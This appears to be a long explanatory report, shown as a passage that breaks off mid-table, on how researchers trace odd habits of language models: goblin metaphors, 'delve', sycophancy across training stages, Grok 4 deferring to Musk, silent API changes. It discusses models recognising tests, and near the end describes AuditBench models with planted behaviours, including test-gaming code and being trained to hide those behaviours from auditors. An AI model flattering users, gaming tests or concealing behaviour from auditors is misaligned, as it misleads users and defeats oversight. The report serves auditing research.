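Kaplan also runs a null test, which compares two samples from the same model under the same conditions. The difference should be about zero, and its size shows how much apparent change is noise. A tester who finds no effect should report how large an effect the experiment could have missed. If no goblins appear in 3,000 answers, the tester can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

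### What the comparison estimates

The goblin experiment estimates this quantity, averaged over the questions:

P(goblin | Nerdy prompt, question, model) − P(goblin | other prompt, question, model)

The model is the same in both terms. The effect of a training choice is a different quantity:

P(goblin | prompt, question, model trained with the reward) − P(goblin | prompt, question, model trained without it)

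A comparative prompt experiment estimates how changing the prompt affects a model's answers. Estimating how the reward design affects them would require keeping the prompt the same and retraining the model with a different reward, which only the company can do. Testing more prompts would make the estimate of the prompt's effect more precise, but it wouldn't bring that estimate closer to the reward design's effect. The estimate also applies only to questions like those in the sample, and to the system as the company was running it at the time.

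### The goblins from outside

According to the shares OpenAI published, a Nerdy answer contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other answers did. Those shares describe ordinary traffic, and people who choose a nerdy personality may ask about fantasy games more often than others do. Sending the same questions under both prompts removes that difference in questions.

If most of the gap remained, the personality setting would clearly matter, but internet slang or fine-tuning examples could explain its effect just as well as a reward could.

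Sending the same Nerdy prompt and questions to successive versions through the API would narrow this down. The prompt is constant, so a rise must come from the models or from whatever the company serves along with them. The following rates are invented:

| System prompt | Goblins per 1,000 answers, earlier model | Goblins per 1,000 answers, later model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other | 1 | 2 |
| Nerdy | 4 | 80 |

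The Nerdy prompt multiplies the rate by 4 in the earlier model and by 40 in the later one. Something that changed between the releases strengthened the effect of the same prompt, so its wording would not be the whole explanation. The difference would also count against old internet slang as the cause, unless the later model had a new base model trained on more of it.

The experiment would still not show whether a reward or fine-tuning data caused the habit. A reward for mentioning creatures under the Nerdy prompt would raise the figure of 80, but so would fine-tuning examples that paired the prompt with answers full of goblins. Testing other personalities, languages or subjects would help only if rewards and examples were known to spread a habit differently, and nobody has established this for the goblins.

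Two releases may behave differently even if the developer changed nothing deliberately. In December 2023, CIO Dive quoted OpenAI as saying that training runs on the same datasets can produce models with noticeably different personalities and writing styles. Because two releases come from separate training runs, collecting a million answers from each would measure those two models very precisely, but not how much such models vary by chance.

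### How many answers it takes

A standard formula gives the number of answers needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p2 − p1)²

Here p1 and p2 are the shares of answers that contain the word in the two groups. The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5 per cent, so an experiment gives a false positive one time in 20 when there is no difference. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80 per cent, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size.

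OpenAI gave no absolute rates, so the table uses an assumed lower rate of 1 answer in 1,000. The two smaller differences are the rises OpenAI reported after the launch of GPT-5.1.

| Difference | Answers containing the word, per 1,000 | Answers needed per group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nerdy compared with the rest, 78 times | 1 and 78 | About 100 |
| "Goblin", up 175 per cent | 1 and 2.75 | About 9,600 |
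| "Gremlin", up 52 per cent | 1 and 1.52 | About 73,000 |

The first row is a rough estimate because the formula is less accurate with so few mentions of goblins, and because the 78 counts mentions, several of which may come from one answer. Even so, anyone could have detected the effect of the Nerdy setting in an afternoon. Detecting the rise in "gremlin" would have taken 146,000 answers across the two groups, though OpenAI could see it in its ordinary traffic.

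These figures depend on the assumed lower rate. If it were 1 in 10,000, every number in the last column would be about ten times as large. Testing ten words with a Bonferroni correction would raise the 9,600 to about 16,300. Even with 9,600 answers per group, the result would rest on only about 10 answers with goblins in one group and 26 in the other.

The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. Asking one question 9,600 times shows little beyond how the model answers that question. Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of most questions but treated the question, not the paraphrase, as the independent unit when calculating the margin of error. Kaplan cites Messing (2026), who found that typical language model evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small.

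Comparing the two groups question by question recovers some precision because it removes differences in how strongly the questions invite metaphors. In Kaplan's tests, most of the noise came from variation in the model's answers, so asking more questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.

### The winter break test

In late 2023, users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy, explaining how to do tasks instead of doing them. One theory was that the model had learned from its training text that people slow down in December, and did less work when told it was December. Rob Lynch, who worked at the legal data company UniCourt, tested this on GPT-4 Turbo through the API. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced Lynch's summary on a blog.

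Lynch sent a model the same coding task under two system prompts, one giving the date as May and the other as December, and collected 477 answers for each. The May answers averaged 4,298 characters and the December answers 4,086. A t-test comparing the averages gave a p-value below 0.00000023, which means a gap this large would be extremely unlikely if the date made no difference and the test's assumptions held.

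van der Watt (2023), in *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, reports an objection from Ian Arawjo, then a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard. The lengths of the answers are not normally distributed, so Arawjo considered the t-test invalid, and found no significant difference with a test suited to such data. CIO Dive also reports that some users had trouble reproducing Lynch's result.

The objection to the t-test is weaker than it sounds, because the test needs only the averages to be roughly normal, and averages of 477 answers usually are, even when the individual lengths are not. The failure to reproduce the result is more damaging, but how much more depends on how many answers the attempt used. Lynch's figures imply that the lengths had a standard deviation of about 630 characters. A replication would therefore need about 140 answers per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting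 a gap of 212 characters, and a failed attempt with 30 per group would be weak evidence against the result.

Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told CIO Dive that the effect was small and could well be chance. It was small, at about 5 per cent of the length, but given the p-value, an unnoticed difference between the two batches is a more likely explanation than chance. For example, if Lynch collected all the May answers first, a change in the service before the December batch could have produced the gap.

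Even a flawless version of Lynch's experiment would not have explained the original complaint, because it varied the date in the prompt for one coding task, while users were asking why the model had become worse at many tasks. Zaharia suggested that text written in December might be less detailed than text written in May, which would trace the effect to the base model's training data. But a reward for brevity that had a stronger effect under a December date would have produced the same two averages.

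### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's views before giving an opinion. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes asking the model, "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict. One word answer only." On the first attempt, Grok searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel".

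Willison knew of two other users who had seen such a search. In a fourth case, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". The Decoder also reports searches for Musk's views on abortion and the First Amendment, so the behaviour was not confined to one question.

A user had pointed out that replacing "who do you" with "who should one" could change the result. When Willison tried it, Grok ran three web searches and two searches of X, then wrote a long answer with a table comparing the two sides instead of the one word requested. The two prompts make a good matched pair because they differ only in whether they ask for Grok's own opinion.

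The comparison also used only one run of each wording. If Grok had looked up Musk half the time under either wording, this result would have occurred a quarter of the time. About 20 runs of each wording would have given an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the lookup rate from 75 to 25 per cent.

Willison also checked Grok's system prompt and the instructions for its search tool. Neither mentioned Musk, and the system prompt, which Grok readily repeated, included an instruction to search for sources representing all sides of a controversy. Willison guessed that Grok looked up Musk's views when asked for an opinion because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. He thought there was a good chance that this behavior was unintended.

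On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation, which Willison quotes. According to xAI, when the model was asked what it thought, it reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, but that as Grok 4 from xAI it could look for what the company or Musk had said and align itself with that. The company added a line to the system prompt telling Grok to base its answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

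Willison's guess held up well, helped by Grok's display of its searches and some of its reasoning. But xAI explained only how the finished model reasoned, not how it came to reason that way. A reward for agreeing with the company would explain that reasoning, but so would fine-tuning examples in which Grok spoke for xAI, or pretraining on many interviews in which employees defer to the owner. xAI blamed none of these, and Willison did not claim to have found a faulty reward.

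### When the system changes during the test

A commercial model can change while its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, notes that companies make many updates without announcing them. Kaplan cites tests that Kirgis and colleagues ran on ChatGPT-5 two months apart, under the same API name. Between those tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed.

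Dated model names, which are supposed to refer to a fixed version, are only partly reassuring. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names for two months and collected 69,600 of the codes that OpenAI returned to identify the configuration behind each answer. They found 223 different codes for GPT-4.1 and 37 for a dated version of GPT-4o, the steadiest of the six. A new code may reflect different hardware or software and does not necessarily mean that the answers changed. OpenAI now marks the code as deprecated and leaves it out of its newer API.

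Within one experiment, sending requests in random order prevents most of the bias that configuration changes could cause. If requests from both groups pass through the same shifting mix of configurations, the shifts add noise but do not favour either group. Random order does not protect comparisons over time or replications. As Ristea and Mavroudis point out, when a later tester fails to reproduce a result, the original may have been wrong, the methods may have differed, or the system may have changed under the same name.

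Routing and personalisation make the chat app harder to study than the API. Wang and colleagues tested seven chat products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on nine benchmarks in spring 2026. They used new accounts with the same subscription, turned off memory and chat history, opened a fresh browser profile for each trial, and disabled tools where they could. The API versions scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average and gave more consistent results when asked again.

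The gap was largest on a sycophancy test, which presents a personal dispute in two versions with the blame reversed and checks whether the model sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better through the API than in the chat app. A tester who used the API to investigate complaints about flattery in the app could have concluded that users were exaggerating.

Wang and colleagues then tried to reproduce the apps' behaviour through the API. Adding system prompts that had circulated publicly made the API about as inconsistent as the apps, but the average gap in scores, ignoring direction, fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the temperature and the amount of reasoning did not reliably close the gap either. Some of it may come from different weights, because the companies do not disclose which version each app runs.

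The amount of reasoning a model does can also hide an effect of its training. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on medical advice in which the share of subtly harmful answers ranged from none to all. With reasoning switched on, the model behaved like one trained only on good advice until the harmful share reached 90 per cent. With reasoning switched off, the same model's behaviour shifted steadily further as the harmful share rose. Kaplan therefore recommends testing with reasoning both on and off, which customers cannot do with GPT-6 Astra.

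Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. They scored each model by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Because the models were asked to identify tests, this does not show that they notice tests unprompted or act differently when they do.

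The risk that a model will answer differently because it recognises a test is probably modest for goblin metaphors. A model has little obvious reason to hide a metaphor, although exam-like questions may get drier answers with fewer metaphors of any kind. Flattery is more worrying, because a model that recognises a sycophancy test could give the approved answer. Kaplan checked for this and found at least as much change on the most test-like questions as on the others, but could not rule it out. Using questions from real conversations reduces the risk.

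### Is the API still serving the same model?

Statisticians have a way to check for silent changes, which is to collect answers at two times, or from two providers, and test whether they could have come from the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed such a test for language models. The tester sends a fixed set of prompts to both systems several times and measures how alike two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same character or token. The distance between the systems is

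average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If A and B are the same model, an answer from A resembles one from B as much as it resembles another from A, and the distance between the two sets of answers is close to zero. To judge whether a measured distance could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between A and B many times and count how often the shuffled groups are at least as far apart.

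Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had compressed to save computing or altered to carry a hidden watermark. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, it had a median power of 77.4 per cent. They then ran it on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each check cost less than a dollar.

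The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts were passages from Wikipedia. This sensitivity helps detect a change but not explain it, since training on almost any data can alter a model's answers to almost any prompt.

Later methods are cheaper or harder to evade. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks each answer from the API among many that the tester generates from a trusted copy of the model. If the API runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The prompts resemble ordinary traffic so that a dishonest provider cannot spot them and send them to the genuine model.

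In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" and record the probabilities of the first token of the reply. This was enough to detect one step of fine-tuning. Over more than four months they monitored 189 services and found 37 suspected changes, none of them on the 19 services run by OpenAI. When they asked several providers about earlier suspected changes, two said they could not share details and two did not reply. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and it needs token probabilities, which GPT-6 Astra does not return.

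Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect model changes without using token probabilities. With the temperature at zero, a model normally answers a given prompt with the same first token every time. They look for prompts on which two first tokens are almost exactly tied, so that both appear in repeated requests. Even a tiny change in the weights tends to break the tie, so that one of the tokens stops appearing. In 23 days of monitoring 53 services, they found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice that the provider Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. The method is of little use on the leading commercial models, however, because they don't let users set the temperature.

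An alarm from any of these tests may have a harmless cause. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), an audit raised an alarm 78 per cent of the time when a different model was answering, and 61 per cent of the time when only the model's reasoning effort had changed. A tester who doesn't keep the effort setting constant could easily mistake a change in effort for a new model.

Tests that allow for innocent differences between providers are worse at detecting meaningful ones. Honest providers choose different temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts. *API-TAIL* (2026) recalibrated adapted versions of Gao and colleagues' test and the ranking test to allow for such choices. With 200 requests, neither could detect a provider that sent 10 per cent of its traffic to another model.

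*API-TAIL* proposes a replacement test that scores how unlikely the claimed model would be to give each answer, adjusts for how unlikely the batch is overall, and counts the answers that still stand out. When another model supplied 10 per cent of the answers, the test detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It failed completely in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release in the same family, running on its developer's own platform. The test requires the claimed model's weights, so nobody outside OpenAI could use it on GPT-6 Astra.

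The practical way to check a closed model for changes is to save a large set of answers now and later use a test like Gao and colleagues' to compare them with new answers to the same prompts under the same settings. A pass is limited evidence of stability. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to unofficial resellers of commercial models, warns that it covers only the prompts in the sample. Testing through the API can also miss changes in a product that uses the model. During the Claude Code decline, Anthropic maintained that its API was unaffected, so such a test could have found no change while the product was getting worse.

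If the model began failing the test just as its mentions of goblins suddenly rose, an outsider would know when to look for a cause, and a shift in users' tastes would be a less likely explanation. But the company might have trained the model with a new reward that week, fine-tuned it on new examples, rewritten a hidden instruction or compressed the weights to save money, and any of these could have caused the failure.

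## Testing a training explanation on open models

When a suspect model is closed, researchers can test the proposed cause on a model whose training is public. Meta has released several Llama models both as base models and after post-training. OLMo and Tülu come with the training data and a checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, from each stage of post-training. Researchers can therefore see at which stage a habit appears, change the suspected cause, and retrain. Any conclusion about ChatGPT or Claude then rests on an analogy between the open model and the closed one.

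### The overuse of "delve"

"Delve" became far more common in scientific abstracts after ChatGPT appeared, probably because scientists were using ChatGPT to write them. One theory was that the human raters whose preferences helped train ChatGPT liked the word. Juzek and Ward tested this theory and several alternatives in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024).

The researchers first searched 26.7 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for overused words. They picked 50 that had become more common between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason, which ruled out words like "omicron". They then had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from its summaries. ChatGPT used 21 of the 50 words significantly more often than the human authors had.

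Juzek and Ward couldn't examine ChatGPT's training text, so they counted the 21 words in preprint abstracts, news and Wikipedia. ChatGPT used the words far more often than they appeared in any of these sources. The words were not especially common in any regional variety of English, although some people had traced "delve" to Nigerian English. These counts make the base model's training text an unlikely explanation. They are weak evidence about the example answers OpenAI used in fine-tuning, which are private and may not resemble Wikipedia.

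Juzek and Ward then compared Llama 2 Base with Llama 2 Chat, which has the same architecture but has also gone through fine-tuning and RLHF. They measured per-word entropy, which they interpret as how unexpected a text is to a model. The base model's entropy was about the same for human abstracts (1.62) as for ChatGPT's (1.63), while the chat model's was lower for ChatGPT's abstracts (0.89) than for human ones (1.05). Architecture alone cannot explain that difference, so something in post-training probably brought Llama closer to ChatGPT's style. But ChatGPT's abstracts differ from human ones in many ways besides these 21 words, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of RLHF.

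Finally, they asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the overused words. Participants slightly preferred abstracts without them, but the difference was not statistically significant. They disliked abstracts that used "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with AI. Some abstracts may also have been clumsy, since ChatGPT had to include words that didn't always suit the topic. Only 607 ratings were relevant to the question. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a preference of 52.4 to 47.6, the size that Juzek and Ward reported a year later, would require about 3,400.

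### A larger study with Llama 3.2

In a follow-up study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) gave the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts to Llama 3.2-3B Base and Llama 3.2-3B Instruct and had each model continue them. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and it used 813 of those more often than the human writers had in the real second halves.

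They gave each word a score, which is its percentage increase from Base to Instruct divided by 1,000:

| Word | Uses per million words, Base | Uses per million words, Instruct | Increase | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 8,343% | 8.3 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 4,794% | 4.8 |
| underscore | 4.3 | 124.9 | 2,829% | 2.8 |

A text's score is the sum of its words' scores, which gives great weight to words that Base rarely used. In a corpus of 2.3 million words, 0.6 per million is one or two occurrences, and two more would have cut the score for "nuanced" by more than half.

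To find out whether people prefer high-scoring texts, Juzek and Ward had Llama Instruct write 500 abstracts on each of 50 topics. They discarded any that contained "delve" or the other well-known AI words, so the experiment did not test "delve". They then selected 30 pairs of abstracts from the rest, each pair on the same topic and of similar length. One abstract in each pair had a high score (7.2 on average) and the other a low score (1.7 on average).

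The researchers recruited 400 people, 90 per cent of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. They excluded 187, mostly for failing attention checks. The remaining participants gave 4,039 ratings and preferred the high-scoring abstracts in 52.4 per cent of them.

The reported p-value, which is below 0.01, overstates the strength of this result because the test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, though they came from 213 people judging the same 30 pairs. Juzek and Ward also report a regression that allows for this, but its p-value is for a test of whether the share of high-scoring choices differs from zero, and the relevant comparison is with 50 per cent. The regression's figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points and a 95 per cent confidence interval from 49.3 to 55.5 per cent. A slight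 preference is still the best guess, but the data don't rule out an even split.

"Nuanced", the word with the highest score, also fits the theory badly. Recruits chose the high-scoring abstract 54.5 per cent of the time when it did not contain "nuanced", but only 46.6 per cent of the time when it did. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out to recruits, as "delve" had. The people who rated answers for Llama may not have minded it, but nobody outside Meta can check whether they did.

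The exclusions are harder to judge. Dropping careless recruits removes random answers, which would have pulled the result towards 50 per cent. But one explanation Juzek and Ward offer is that hurried raters treat impressive words as a sign of quality. If that is right, the recruits who rushed may have been most like real raters.

### How a slight preference could grow

Training can amplify a preference as small as 52.4 to 47.6 enough to make a word many times more common. In a standard reward model, the difference in reward between two texts is the logarithm of the odds that people choose one over the other, which here is log(52.4/47.6), or 0.096. By the exponential formula for an ideally trained model, the odds of the favoured kind of text then grow by a factor of exp(0.096/β), where β is the weight of the drift penalty. Text that made up 10 per cent of the model's answers would rise to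 about 23 per cent with β at 0.1, and to 55 per cent with β at 0.04.

So weak preferences for certain words could be enough to make those words more common, provided the reward model picks them up. Juzek and Ward have not shown that this happens, because they did not train a model on their ratings. The same arithmetic would amplify any other slight preference, such as one for longer sentences.

Even a firm preference would not show that preference training caused the difference between Base and Instruct. Instruct also went through instruction tuning (fine-tuning on example answers), training to use tools, and safety training. Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible cause because none of the others is known to make models overuse words. But if another model wrote some of the example answers, imitating them would teach Llama that model's vocabulary. People had previously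 blamed RLHF for text-davinci-002's repetitive answers, but OpenAI had trained that model by imitation. Separating these causes requires a checkpoint saved between the training stages.

### At which stage does sycophancy appear?

Researchers have such checkpoints for several open models and have used them mainly to study sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues examined the preferences behind RLHF in 2023 and found that both people and the reward models trained on human choices often prefer well-written sycophantic answers. Many later papers concluded that preference training causes sycophancy, and this became the usual explanation. But a bias in the preferences shows only which way they would push a model. The model could already be sycophantic before that training begins.

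Yang and colleagues tested OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 after each stage. All three models went through supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimisation (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues' method of training directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, or a close relative of it. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 then had reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. These are the sycophancy rates for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, in per cent:

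| Test | Base | After fine-tuning | After DPO | Final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinions | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Flatters or indulges the user when giving advice | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |

Across the three models and three tests, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. For OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose most in the final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded checkable answers. Someone looking for a reward that favoured flattery might not have examined that stage.

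This doesn't fully rule out human preferences as a cause of OLMo's sycophancy. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, leading commercial models wrote many of the fine-tuning examples, and those models had also gone through preference training. Some of the sycophancy could therefore have come from another company's reward and reached OLMo through the examples.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same model. They asked it 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer with one of 11 short objections, such as "Are you sure?". OLMo 3 gave up its correct answer 12 per cent of the time after fine-tuning and 32 per cent after DPO. In Yang and colleagues' tests, which used mathematical and medical questions and increasingly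 forceful objections, the model already gave way 60 per cent of the time before DPO. The training stage that looks responsible therefore depends on how the researchers apply pressure.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain part of the disagreement. A model's answer changes only if a suggestion moves it further than the lead its own answer had to begin with:

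lead = log(probability of own answer) − log(probability of suggested answer)

Suppose a base model assigns 60 per cent probability to its own answer and 30 per cent to the user's suggested answer, for a lead of 0.7 (the natural log of their ratio). A suggestion that reduces the lead by 1 changes the model's answer. After post-training, the probabilities might be 95 and 2 per cent, for a lead of 3.9. A suggestion that reduces this lead by 2 leaves the answer unchanged, although it moves the model twice as far. Counting changed answers would therefore make the post-trained model look more independent.

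Using this measure on 13 checkpoints, Yao and colleagues found two behaviours that arose at different stages of training. Every base model already gave weight to a claim in the prompt, and more to a professor's than to an unreliable stranger's. Abandoning an answer when the user merely objected was rare in the base models they could test but appeared in every post-trained model. This behaviour was already present after fine-tuning, and DPO then reduced it in Tülu 3 but increased it in OLMo 2.

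A base model may already have the behavior that a test tries to trace to later training. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tracked 30 open models from 10 families across 741 training checkpoints. They wrote the model's first verdict on a moral question themselves, then had the user disagree. In OLMo 3, disagreement changed the verdict more often than a neutral reply did, and this gap rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps. The rise came late in the base model's training, just after its developers had added instruction data. Comparing only the finished base model with the released model would not have revealed it.

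Preference training can also weaken a habit. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) tests five checkpoints of a small OLMo 2 model that became more likely to repeat a move in a game when shown that the move had failed. The base model already did this, fine-tuning changed it little, and DPO, the preference training step, removed most of it. A user who blamed preference training for the trace of the habit left in the final model would have been wrong.

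### Retraining with a different cause

Blank and colleagues retrained OLMo 3 to find out what made a habit grow during a particular training stage. For about half of the original preference pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, had written the chosen answer and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, the rejected answer. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on just these pairs produced a model that gave in 35 per cent of the time. When they swapped the chosen and rejected labels, the rate fell to 0.6 per cent, from a starting rate of 12 per cent.

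Blank and colleagues also trained 15 models using different pairs of teachers. The log ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76 per cent of the variation among the resulting models. The result also held for Tülu 3. Its official DPO stage had slightly reduced sycophancy, but when they replaced the answers with ones from the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled.

These experiments show that the choice of teachers can cause sycophancy in these models. It is less clear that the teachers' own sycophancy causes it. Larger models were often more sycophantic, so the students may have been learning to resemble large models in general, including their tendency to give in to users.

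Reading the preference data would not have revealed the problem. Only 11 examples, 0.004 per cent of the total, contained a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in. An AI judge found agreement with the user's view in 5.9 per cent of chosen answers and 6.4 per cent of rejected ones. Removing the 60,000 examples that a tracing method ranked as most responsible did not reduce sycophancy. The data looked harmless, like the number sequences that passed on a liking for owls. An analysis like Sharma and colleagues' can therefore find a bias in preference data, but the data may still cause sycophancy even if the analysis finds no bias.

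Other behaviours are easier to trace. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) applied the same method to an OLMo 2 model that had learned during DPO to comply with certain harmful requests. Blank and colleagues report that removing 30,000 preference pairs, about 8 per cent of the data, reduced that behaviour by 63 per cent. Each such check requires rerunning the whole DPO stage.

Researchers can run the same kind of test on reinforcement learning if they have the rollouts. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) trained a small Qwen model to answer one nonsense word with another, using fine-tuning to start the habit and reinforcement learning to strengthen it. In three runs, retraining without the rollouts that had strengthened the habit cut its rate by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points. Leaving out the same number of other rollouts made no difference. Each rate came from only 20 test prompts,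 so the smallest drop amounts to three answers. Still, the experiment is close to the one that would settle the goblin case.

### Reconstructing the reward

Some researchers try to recover the reward by comparing a model's outputs before and after reinforcement learning. They check the result by training the model with a reward they already know.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried to recover the rewards behind two small models, of 70 million and 410 million parameters, that they had trained to avoid toxic language. For each model, they looked for a reward that scored non-toxic outputs from the trained model above toxic outputs from the same model before that training. The recovered rewards correctly classified 84 and 89 per cent of test sentences as toxic or non-toxic.

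Those figures are a poor measure of how closely the recovered rewards matched the real one. The recovered rewards classified sentences slightly better than the reward that had trained the models, so they cannot have been exact copies. Several versions performed about equally well but scored sentences differently, some mainly penalising toxic text and others mainly rewarding non-toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues also knew in advance that the reward concerned toxicity and chose their examples accordingly. An outsider investigating an odd habit would not know that.

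In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) mixed one answer from the trained model with four from the earlier one for each prompt, then trained a network to score the trained model's answer highest. For an ideally trained model, the scores should approach the true reward, up to a constant for each prompt. The method needs only sampled answers, and doesn't require token probabilities or sorting the answers by toxicity or any other quality.

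Beigi and colleagues tested their reward-recovery method on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and the two gave the same answer the higher score in 84 to 88 per cent of pairs. The researchers then trained new models on the recovered rewards. A GPT-4 judge preferred the new models' answers to the original models' 46 to 49 per cent of the time, so the two sets of answers were nearly indistinguishable.

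This is good evidence that the method captures a reward's general character, but weaker evidence that it would reveal a reward for a rare habit. A recovered reward that disagrees with the real one on about one pair in seven could miss a small bonus for goblins and still have a high correlation. To identify which features of a recovered reward are faulty, Beigi and colleagues also need roughly 100 to 500 examples of the bad behaviour, so someone must already have noticed it. Both methods need outputs from the reference model, which outsiders don't have for closed models.

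### From an open model to a closed one

Llama and ChatGPT have different base models, data and raters, so a result about one may not hold for the other. Huang and Cai found that even models with the same base can respond very differently to disagreement. In one of their questions, someone put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. When the user disagreed with the model's verdict, the probability that Hermes 3 would change it rose from 12 to 94 per cent. For Meta's Instruct model, built on the same Llama 3.1 base, it rose only from 49 to 60 per cent.

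They also measured how well one model's behaviour predicts where another will give way. For the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, they listed the fifth of questions on which the released model gave way most. A list made from its own DPO checkpoint was 90 per cent correct, and one made from a different model with the same base was 50 per cent correct, against 20 per cent by chance. An outsider studying a closed model has neither its earlier checkpoints nor a model known to share its base, and so should expect to predict details even less accurately.

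Analogies work better for broad claims about what can cause a habit. In terms of Bayes' rule, an experiment on an open model measures how likely the habit would be given a certain cause, which we would otherwise have to guess. It does not show how likely the closed model's developer was to have introduced that cause. A single open model that has the habit without the reward can also refute the claim that only a reward could have produced it. The base models that already deferred to claims in the prompt are counterexamples of this kind.

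The "delve" studies give reason to suspect that rater preferences lead models to overuse words like "delve", but nobody has yet shown that training on such preferences has this effect. Blank and colleagues did show that changing who wrote the preference pairs was enough to make OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 more sycophantic. Similar pairs could therefore explain sycophancy in any model whose developer might have used them, including GPT-4o, but no one can tell from GPT-4o's answers whether OpenAI did.

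## How well auditors find behaviours planted in models

Outsiders who explain a commercial model's odd habit rarely learn whether they were right, so they cannot tell how reliable their methods are. Researchers therefore plant a behaviour in a model and give the model to an auditor who doesn't know what they planted. Because the researchers know the right answer, they can count how often the auditor finds it.

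In an auditing game, auditors try to find a behaviour that researchers have planted in a model. A human team can play only once per model, because afterwards it knows what the behaviour is. An automated auditor can start from scratch each time, so researchers can rerun the game with different tools and see which ones help.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues released 56 models for auditing games in February 2026 (*AuditBench*). Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct trained to play a fictitious model, PRISM-4, with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in ordinary conversation, while others appear only in certain circumstances. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and another responds to impossible programming problems with code that returns the answers the tests expect.

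The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In the first, they fine-tuned the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In the second, they fine-tuned it on 40,000 synthetic documents about evaluators discovering the behaviour in PRISM-4. Many of the resulting models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to. They trained half of the models to imitate answers that did not reveal the behaviour. They trained the other half with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also pushes a model away from answers marked as bad, in this case confessions.

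The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, instructed to find the planted behaviour. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The auditor ran 16 times on each of the 56 models with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs.

| Tool added to chat | Successful runs | Could a customer of a leading commercial API use it? |
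| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% | Yes |
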